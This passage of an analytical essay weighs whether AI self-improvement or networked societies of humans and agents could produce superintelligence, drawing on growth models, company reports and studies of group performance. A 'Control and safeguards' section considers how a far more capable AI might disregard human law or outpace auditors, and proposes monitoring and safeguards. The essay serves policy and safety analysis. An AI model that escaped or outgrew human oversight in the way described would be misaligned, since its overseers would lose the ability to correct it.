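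A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of the argument. A superteacher would be better than anyone at teaching, including at teaching teachers, so superteachers would train still better ones and cause a "teaching explosion". This seems unlikely, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how far they can improve. AI designers can avoid the second problem by rebuilding the "pupil", but the first still applies to AI as a doubt about the proportionality thesis.

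The argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. As Chalmers points out, it would work with programming ability alone, provided that better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. But an explosion in programming ability would lead to an explosion in science or wisdom only if those rose with it, and he thinks that is more plausible for science than for happiness.

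### When research gets harder and researchers get faster

A simple model makes the proportionality thesis easier to test. In it, "capability" means the efficiency of AI software, so when capability doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. The important number, r, is how many times capability doubles each time total research to date doubles.

Suppose a company has done 100 researcher-years of work so far, and AI now does all its research. If r = 0.5, the company must quadruple its total research to double capability. The first doubling takes 300 more researcher-years, and the second takes 1,200. The second doubling requires four times as much work, but there are only twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes twice as long.

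If r = 2, capability doubles when the total reaches about 141 researcher-years and doubles again when it reaches 200. The second doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work as the first, but with twice as many researchers it takes about 0.7 times as long.

In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and researchers get through it twice as fast. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is therefore

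2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| All of them, however many | no limit | no limit | about 41 |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, so the model must break down before then. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research, and capability doubles only three times in the first seven years. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise starts with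 the question of under what conditions a positive feedback loop makes growth accelerate.

In the growth formula that Sandberg gives, X′ = gX^φ, this model has φ = 2 − 1/r, so φ is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. With r = 1.2, an explosion still occurs in the model, but it takes about 110 months instead of 41.

Yudkowsky gave a more extreme version in 1996. He reasoned that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, AIs doing the research would need two years for the first doubling, then one year, then six months, and would reach the limit after four years. The time halves at each step only if every doubling takes no more work than the one before, which is like making r infinite. He no longer endorses that calculation.

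### How large r might be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. The number of staff at leading AI companies and the supply of chips have both been roughly tripling, so r is about 1, which is on the boundary.

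However, the estimate of efficiency growth is very uncertain, and their paper lists several others. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, one estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 in the largest. Estimates for the whole process of making a model are 3.5 and 10. If research effort triples each year, these four figures give values of r of about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1, which cover nearly every outcome from a fizzle to an explosion.

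Research effort is also hard to measure, because companies do not publish how much they spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes.

Researchers at Forethought are more inclined to expect an explosion. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software progress could keep accelerating even though AI companies must wait for experiments and training runs. Better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so researchers might keep shortening the wait.

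In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, and the figures count only gains from software, so new chips could add more. Even three years' progress in one would be alarming if governments expected only one year's worth. But Davidson and Houlden call these figures guesses, and a jump of three or even ten years is far from the infinity in the formula.

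### Is the loop strong enough now?

AI currently does only part of the research, so whether the loop can sustain itself depends on both r and how much a company's research effort increases when its AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the second with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare AI models.

On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r = 1, those 4.5 points must at least double the company's research effort for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. That is roughly 15 per cent more effort for each point.

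They then compare this with what happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and Joel Becker and colleagues had even found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A doubling of software efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, so the loop would not sustain itself.

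The fourfold figure comes from engineers judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even if engineers did work four times as fast, research as a whole wouldn't speed up fourfold, because much of its cost is computation for experiments. Both points suggest the loop is weaker than 9 per cent. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, since newer models seem to help more than older ones did.

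The larger uncertainty is r. If it were 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point and the same 9 per cent would be enough, reversing the result. In a note about an earlier version of the paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the authors call their estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR is an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

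An acceleration might also start and then stop. Suppose making an AI model has two necessary parts, each requiring 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the computation for the second part reduces the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again reduces the total to 62.5. However much AI improves that part, the total never falls below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

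Software progress may also depend on a growing supply of chips. Past software improvements have worked better in large training runs than in small ones, which may mean that good algorithms need ever more chips. Software gains would then dwindle if the supply stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer.

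### What AI companies report

Claims that recursive self-improvement has already begun are hard to assess because people use the term differently. As METR notes, some apply it whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for a loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. AI companies have published considerable evidence in 2026 that AI is helping to improve AI, though most of it consists of self-reported figures.

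Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026), describes how the company's engineers moved from writing all their code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent. Anthropic also reports that each engineer adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. More lines don't necessarily mean more discoveries, because an agent may write longer code or do jobs that nobody would have bothered with.

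Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's judgement with that of human researchers on decisions in AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This measure is more relevant than lines of code, because choosing what to try next is often thought to be the part of research that AI does worst. But Anthropic was again assessing its own product.

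OpenAI has published a chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find agents worth using, or at least worth trying, but spending is an input to research and can rise without research getting faster.

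Results from other sources are mixed. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic's engineers, though both groups were judging their own work. The companies' reports on new models show that AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at fully autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

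*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against inferring too much from AI's growing share of the work. An explosion requires each round of improvements to increase the capacity for improvement in the next. If AI writes all the code but all the new ideas come from people, a company may get one large increase in speed and then continue at a steady pace. To detect an explosion, researchers would need to check whether equal gains in capability produce successively larger gains in research.

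### A mind in a vat

The two versions of the singularity differ in what improves, and therefore in what people should watch for.

| | Society becomes a superintelligence | AI improves AI |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | Links between people, computers and AI agents | AI software, and later perhaps hardware |
| Where the loop runs | Wherever people and agents use the network | In AI research, possibly at one company |
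| How fast | Over decades, in Heylighen's forecast | Possibly several years' progress in one |
| Who is in control | Nobody in particular | Whoever runs the leading system, if they can control it |
| What follows for policy | Build institutions for a mixed society | Watch for acceleration and prepare safeguards |

Heylighen and Chalmers argued about the second row in 2012, in a set of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. Heylighen objected that intelligence cannot grow in a closed "brain in a vat". He argued that a mind needs a body and surroundings that respond to what it does, because without them it has no source of values with which to judge which changes are improvements. He thought a self-improving AI cut off from the world would slow down and level off instead of exploding.

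Chalmers replied that his argument did not require a brain in a vat. Engineers could put an AI in a robot body, surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a whole environment along with the brain. This would take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but he thought the argument would otherwise still hold. He found Heylighen's point about values intriguing, but Heylighen's only reason for it was that values need a rich environment, so Chalmers saw no problem for an AI that had one.

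Chalmers is right that this doesn't make superintelligence impossible, and today's AI systems are hardly in a vat, since they learn from human writing and work with millions of people. But his reply concedes an important point to Heylighen about speed. The more an AI's progress depends on the outside world, the less its own speed matters. An AI can try a shorter program thousands of times in an afternoon, but to find out whether a drug is safe, it must wait for patients to take it.

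Cunningham and colleagues have a similar worry. They distinguish narrow abilities, which improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. An explosion could occur in narrow abilities but not in broad ones. AI might then make extraordinary progress in mathematics, software and games, where it can check its own answers, but only ordinary progress in messier fields. Gains could still spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples.

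In the same exchange, the economist Robin Hanson came closer to the collective view. He argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence would eventually reach AI++ anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy make whole communities more capable. Chalmers answered that three points a decade gives only 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. He agreed that cultural and economic development may be more powerful, but saw little reason to think that within centuries it could make a community as far superior to today's as a person is to a mouse.

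The reply works against past growth but less well against Evans and colleagues, who expect AI agents to join the community in enormous numbers. Adding billions of new minds is a different kind of change from rising test scores. Chalmers's definitions leave some room for this, because he counts people who think with the help of sufficiently advanced technology as artificial, so they could qualify as AI+. But he expects any system that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because brains are slow and their structure is hard to change.

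### One laboratory or the whole economy

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an intelligence explosion would happen in one place or everywhere at once. Hanson argued that gains would spread through the whole economy, as they generally do when companies buy, copy and build on one another's improvements. Yudkowsky argued that one system could pull ahead, since an AI that improves its own design can use each gain to find the next. Yudkowsky later returned to the difference between "local" and "distributed" explosions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he treats the subject as a question about how much is gained by using thought to improve thinking.

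In the model with r, how much a small lead matters depends on the value of r. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, but one is three months behind and neither learns from the other. If r = 2, the leader starts about 15 per cent ahead. After two years it is 38 per cent ahead, and after three years it has about 2.6 times its rival's capability. If r = 1, the leader stays about 19 per cent ahead. If r = 0.5, the lead shrinks from a third at the start to about 7 per cent after three years.

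So Yudkowsky's outcome requires both a high r and a laboratory that can keep its discoveries to itself. The second condition is hard to meet, because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors can learn from a product by using it. If those three months fell to two weeks, the leader would be much closer to its rival until very near the end, when progress would be so fast that even a two-week delay might leave the rival too far behind.

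Leaks could also help to start an explosion. Suppose there are only two companies, and a 10 per cent improvement at either one leads to a further 6 per cent there and, through leaks, a further 5 per cent at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, since 6 per cent is less than 10. But if both begin with a 10 per cent improvement, each gains 11 per cent in the next round, and the gains keep growing. This would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, with machines improving machines, but, as Hanson expected, it would happen across an industry rather than within one system.

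In another loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already within individual companies. The loop gives Hanson some support, because a company earns that revenue only if others find its AI useful, but the company with the best AI may also earn the most. This loop is slower than one inside software, because a company can install a better program in a day but needs much longer to build a data centre.

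### Control and safeguards

Hanson thinks familiar institutions could handle the arrival of smarter machines. He compares it to the ordinary conflict between generations, in which older people want to keep some power and younger ones want to take over. Contracts help, because the old can pay the young for certain kinds of loyalty. Chalmers doubts that this would work with AI+, because humans might have too little to offer in return and a much more powerful system might have no reason to respect human law. He thinks the AI's values would matter most, but warns, citing the history of indigenous peoples and their invaders, that even similar values may not be enough.

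This is also a problem for Evans and colleagues' hope that courts, auditors and other institutions could keep a society of AI agents in order. Such institutions work best when no member can overpower all the others. If r is low and discoveries spread, this may remain true for a long time. But if one system pulls far ahead, an auditor that was once its equal may be unable to keep it in check a few months later.

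The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system more intelligent than humans that would stop anyone from building another until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a safe nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so by the time it was ready, somebody else would probably have built a more intelligent one. A worldwide project much larger than any other might avoid this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate one, and a single rogue project could undo it.

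Eth and Davidson make the more modest recommendation that AI companies monitor for early signs of a software explosion and put strong technical safeguards in place before they automate AI research. A company that waits until progress has accelerated will have less time to test each new system. Cunningham and colleagues add that governments would also fall behind, and that a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries. They ask companies to publish what they spend on AI researchers, chips and staff, and how much of their progress comes from AI.

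Monitoring inside companies might miss an explosion that ran through a whole industry, since each company's own feedback loop could look too weak to sustain itself. Somebody would have to add up the effects companies have on one another. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make a related distinction between feedback loops, the classic one being in software, and consider how each would affect the distribution of power. A software explosion could happen with the chips a company already has, whereas one that also needed new hardware would involve many more firms and governments.

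Last's proposal to open advanced technology to everyone would make it harder for one laboratory to pull ahead, which is a large part of what he wants. But sharing discoveries would also strengthen the feedback between laboratories, and could turn several loops that would each have died out into one that keeps growing.

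## Whether groups think better than their best members

For society to become a superintelligence, connecting minds must not only get more work done but also make the group do better than its best member could alone, which is the strict test of collective intelligence.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write this standard as an inequality:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is how well member i does alone on problem x, g is how well the group does, and I is how the members interact. The group has to beat the highest individual score, not the average. If four doctors score 50, 60, 60 and 85 on a test of diagnosis and their joint answers score 75, the group has beaten three of its members but still falls short of this standard, because a patient would do better to see the fourth doctor alone.

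Li and colleagues also require the group to do this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. That requirement suits their experiment on a loose society of AI agents, but it is too strict for the collective view, since Evans and colleagues expect much of a group's ability to come from its institutions. If a hospital outperforms its best doctor because it has good rules about second opinions, it still counts as a group that outperforms its best member.

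### A vote among accountants

Suppose three accountants vote on whether an invoice is genuine. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one accountant's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right on 34.3 per cent of invoices (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right on another 44.1 per cent (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any one accountant.

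But colleagues often make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that one invoice in five contains a trick that the firm's training never covered, and every accountant gets those invoices wrong. On the other invoices, each accountant is right 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so each still scores 70 per cent overall.

| Accountants voting | Majority is right if mistakes are independent | Majority is right if one trick fools everyone |
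|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A large panel whose members make independent mistakes is almost never wrong, but the shared blind spot limits its accuracy to 80 per cent, and adding the last ninety accountants makes practically no difference.

Now suppose one of the 101 has seen the trick before, but is otherwise no better than her colleagues. Alone, she would be right 90 per cent of the time. On the panel, she is outvoted a hundred to one on every trick invoice, so the panel still scores 80 per cent, worse than she would alone. But a group needs only one member who can find the right answer if the others can reliably recognise it. If she can show her colleagues how the trick works, and they can check it, the panel will be right almost every time.

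Even when members' mistakes are independent, a group can do worse than its best member if their abilities differ enough. Suppose the best of three accountants is right 80 per cent of the time and the other two are equally accurate. A majority vote beats her only if each of the others is right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, the vote is right about 83 per cent of the time. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, that falls to about 74 per cent, which is worse than relying on her alone.

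Groups can also outperform their best member by dividing the work. Suppose a fraud shows up only when someone compares a year of delivery records with a year of bank statements, and the firm has a week to find it. Two accountants who each read one set may find the fraud when neither could have done so alone in a week. Dividing the work helps much less when each step depends on the one before, because most of the team must wait, and each person then needs to learn what the others have done.

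### Are some groups cleverer than others?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a factor called general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that called for different kinds of collaboration. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many scores.

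One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance across the tasks, according to the summary in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* The usual figure for individuals is 30 to 50 per cent. Woolley and colleagues called the factor collective intelligence, or *c*, and found that it was not strongly linked to the average or highest intelligence of the group's members.

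The largest later analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports them. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, about four people per group, and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how well members collaborated, which predicted it about twice as well as their individual skill did. Groups with more women also did better, which Riedl and colleagues attribute to social perceptiveness, the ability to sense what other people are thinking and feeling.

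This is encouraging for the collective view, because if collaboration matters more than individual skill, society could become more intelligent by connecting the same people better. But a correlation doesn't show that improving a group's collaboration would improve its results by the same amount. Some groups may collaborate well because their members already find the work easy.

The factor also doesn't test the strict standard, because it compares groups with one another. A group could rank first among all 1,356 and still do worse than its cleverest member. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, treats research on *c* as separate from research on "synergy".

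Other researchers doubt how much the factor can predict. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of only .26 (plausible range .10 to .40) between *c* and performance on separate tasks, which means that *c* accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between groups on those tasks. The members' own intelligence could explain part of that 7 per cent, because most of the studies had not controlled for it.

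In a second analysis, Rowe and colleagues found almost no relationship between members' IQ and group performance, with a correlation of .06. This seems to favour *c*, but the analysis covered only five samples, and they warned that it was too early to conclude that collective intelligence matters more. The review *High-performing teams* reports this result, along with work by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found that a single factor fitted only well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning. Planning, creative work and tasks with conflicting motives involved several different abilities. Running a society mostly involves tasks of the second kind, so a group's score on puzzles may be a poor predictor of how well it would govern.

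### Crowds that can see their own guesses

Groups can also pool their guesses without working together at all. Suppose three people estimate the length of a border that is really 100 kilometres long, and guess 90, 110 and 130. Their average, 110, is 10 kilometres out. A result called the diversity prediction theorem relates this error to the individual ones:

collective error = average individual error − diversity.

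The squared errors of the three guesses are 100, 100 and 900, which average about 367. Diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from 110, or about 267. The difference is 100, the square of the group's 10-kilometre error.

Diversity cannot be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. The theorem does not guarantee that a group will beat its best member, and in this example the group only ties with its two best guessers.

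If the three then see one another's guesses and move closer together, to 105, 110 and 115, their individual guesses improve on average. But the group's answer is still 110, and the person who guessed 105 is now closer to the true length than the group is. The range of guesses also no longer includes the true length. A mapmaker who consulted all three might trust their answer because they agree so closely.

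*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and were paid for accuracy, not for agreement. For two of the questions they saw the group's average after every round, for two they saw everybody's estimates, and for two they saw no information about the others' estimates.

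Seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates much less diverse without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth also tended to lie towards the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues call this influence mild, since nobody could argue, use their status or put pressure on anyone.

Even before the students saw one another's answers, the crowd did well only with the right kind of average. Many people misjudged the order of magnitude, and a few huge guesses pulled the ordinary average up. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the guesses was 2,644. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of huge guesses, was 132. Geometric means were closer to the truth than individual first guesses in 77 per cent of cases, compared with only 21 per cent for ordinary averages. Using a crowd's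 wisdom therefore requires some knowledge of its likely mistakes.

Later work makes the result look less general. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces an earlier experiment's results. In that model, influence can help or harm, depending on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect also depends on how much a few central people dominate the network, combined with how spread out the first estimates are. A dominant person will presumably help if their estimate is right.

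The students in Zurich could share numbers but not reasons, so a student who had just read the murder statistics could not have told the others. Groups that can exchange reasons may do better, and *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which groups that learned from one another beat their best individuals. But large networks often show people what is popular without the reasons for it. Heylighen and Bollen's learning web showed each visitor the links that earlier visitors had strengthened, so earlier clicks influenced later ones.

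### People working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. They showed losses on tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something than on decision tasks. Combining the two tended to improve on the better one's results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

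A made-up example shows how a person can make a good system's results worse. An AI reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor who reviews its work overrules it 12 times, correcting five mistakes but changing seven right answers to wrong ones. The doctor may well feel useful for catching the five mistakes, but the pair gets 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone. For the pair to beat the AI, the doctor needs to know when to trust it, which is again the problem of recognising the better answer.

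The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. Better AI could make the pattern worse, because it will outperform people on more tasks. Newer systems might also help if they explain their answers in ways people can check.

Much of the newer evidence on productivity, including Becker and colleagues' study of engineers and METR's survey of technical workers, compares people who have AI with people who don't. It cannot settle this question because the strict standard also requires a comparison with the AI working alone.

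*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026) examines whether several AI agents serve a user better than one. Researchers had worked out principles for scaling up agent systems in tests without users. When agents do serve users, according to the paper, the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design. This is a sensible starting point for a company choosing between one agent and several, but it doesn't mean that teams of agents never help.

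### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools, instructions and computing budget were the same throughout, so a team had to divide among its members a budget that a single agent could use alone. This is a harder test for teams than the strict standard, because the best member gets the whole team's resources.

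Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. This average hides enormous differences:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
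| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can study news and regulations, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combines their findings. Teams with a coordinator succeeded on 63 per cent of these tasks, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent working alone.

Teams did badly on the Minecraft tasks because the work could not be usefully divided. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, while the others used up the budget on messages.

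Teams usually did worse than a single agent once that agent could succeed on about 45 per cent of tasks, because there was less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stayed the same. This is a problem for the idea that society's intelligence will come from ever larger numbers of agents, since better models will pass 45 per cent on more tasks. But people will also give better models harder tasks, and the threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results.

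Teams whose members never communicated did especially badly, succeeding on 37 per cent of tasks overall, compared with 47 per cent for a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues blame this partly on duplicated errors, which the agents had no chance to correct. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share some blind spots, and copies of one model will share most of them. The agents' work also overlapped in the other teams, by 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. These agents are more like the accountants who fall for the same trick than the ones who make independent mistakes.

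The comparison was a little unfair to the isolated agents, because a program joined their answers together without taking a vote or choosing the best. The paper also reports that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate how much extra work the failures of coordination caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

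### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on the internal debate in reasoning models, which they say "causally accounts" for the models' advantage on hard problems. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which compared how reasoning models and ordinary language models worked through 8,262 problems.

Questions, changes of perspective and self-contradictions appeared much more often in the reasoning models' written reasoning than in the ordinary models', even when it was not any longer. In one chemistry problem, a second AI model used as a judge identified five distinct voices, including a sceptic that kept checking assumptions and another that recalled similar reactions. The ordinary model's reasoning on such problems read like a monologue.

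To test whether this conversation helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a small reasoning model that goes with surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!" They strengthened the pattern while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, typically ones like making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the model checked its results and tried other approaches more often.

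This is good evidence that prompting a model to reconsider can help it with puzzles, but weaker evidence that debate explains why reasoning models do well in general. Suppressing the same pattern lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, so the model's normal performance can't have depended on it much. Strengthening other conversational patterns chosen at random produced far smaller gains. Surprise may help mainly by making the model check its work, whether or not it is simulating a group.

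The training experiments are more persuasive. A model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question and contradict itself. Models first trained on simulated dialogues then improved faster than models first trained on monologues with the same correct answers. In one pair, the dialogue-trained model scored 40 per cent after 150 training steps, and the monologue-trained model scored 18 per cent. With another model, the version not trained on dialogues eventually caught up. All of these models were very small, with three billion parameters, and their main task was arithmetic.

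None of this tests the strict standard, because one network produces all the voices. If the network has never learned some fact, no voice can supply it. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no side on whether the model is simulating a group or a single mind that imagines one. Their findings might weaken the case for a society of agents. If one model can hold a useful debate by itself, with every voice able to see everything the others have written, many of the benefits of a group may be available without the work of coordinating one.

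### Two million agents and few replies

Moltbook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. Evans and colleagues call it and the software behind its agents "embryonic glimpses" of a society of humans and machines. Li and colleagues tested Moltbook by posting problems there from accounts that looked like ordinary agents' accounts.

They began with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard problems in many subjects. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. Both are among the models that most often power Moltbook's agents. On Moltbook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 per cent.

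The collective lost so heavily mostly because more than 98 per cent of the questions got no comment. On the 35 that did, the discussions reached the right answer three times, while the two models working alone reached it five and seven times. With such small numbers, a couple of lucky threads could have changed the result. The quality of the comments is better evidence. About three-quarters were superficial or irrelevant, and many offered praise or expressed interest without attempting the problem.

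Li and colleagues also removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the remaining discussion to nine AI models. Three did better than they had without it, one did the same and five did worse. One comment helped GPT-5.1 identify why a shape was not an ellipsoid, but such useful advice was rare.

Easier tasks showed that much of the problem was agents not replying at all. The researchers posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts across separate comments, so an agent had to read several to find the answer. Ninety-three of the problems got no reply. Twelve replies to the others attempted an answer, and eleven were right. In another test, agents only had to continue a count by reading the last number and posting the next. Thirty-five of the 50 threads got no reply, and 6 of the 17 comments in the other threads continued the count correctly.

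The agents could usually combine information from others when they tried, but hardly any tried. Moltbook didn't reward them for solving a stranger's problem, so they had no reason to. A physicist who posted an exam question on an ordinary human social network might get a similar response, and that wouldn't show that people can't do physics together. The experiment undermines any hope that intelligence will appear by itself once enough agents share a platform, but not the proposal by Evans and colleagues that well-designed institutions could produce it.

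Agents can also cooperate more than Moltbook suggests. METR reported that in July 2026 hundreds of them coordinated although nobody had told them to.

### From a team of four to a whole society

Most of these experiments involve very small groups. The human groups in Riedl and colleagues' analysis had about four members, and the teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested had at most four agents. A team of four has six pairs of people who can talk to each other, and eight billion people have about 32 billion billion. A society cannot work like a large team meeting, so it relies on prices, published work, Wikipedia articles and other traces that people can use without meeting. We can learn rather little about how well those work from studies of conversation in small groups.

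A society almost automatically outperforms its best member on broad tasks, because no one person could grow its food, treat its patients and fly its aeroplanes. Societies have long had this advantage, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence is coming.

A single hard problem is a better test. Even a mathematician who proves a theorem that no one else could prove relies on the group, because other people taught her. Thousands of people who could not have found the proof can then check it and use it. Unlike the accountant who loses every vote, she can show everyone that she is right. Societies should therefore outperform their members most clearly in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, such as mathematics and software. In economic policy, millions of people can share a mistake for a long time, because the results of a decision may take ten years to appear and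 even then be unclear.

The experiments give little support to the idea that a group's advantage keeps growing as it adds members. The largest average gain in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study was on financial tasks, where success rose from 35 to 63 per cent, and Moltbook shows that two million agents can add nothing. Bostrom's threshold for a collective superintelligence is much higher than beating the group's best member.

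More connection could even make a society's mistakes less independent. If a million people judge a new medicine independently, many of their errors will cancel out, but if they all ask the same AI model, their opinions together may contain little more information than a single opinion.

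## Whether a society could be aware

How well a group performs is a separate question from whether it has experiences of its own. Philosophers often put the second question in Thomas Nagel's terms, asking whether there is something it is like to be a given thing. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat and nothing it is like to be a chair. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, asks whether a company or a state is like the bat or the chair in this respect.

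### From rabbits to the United States

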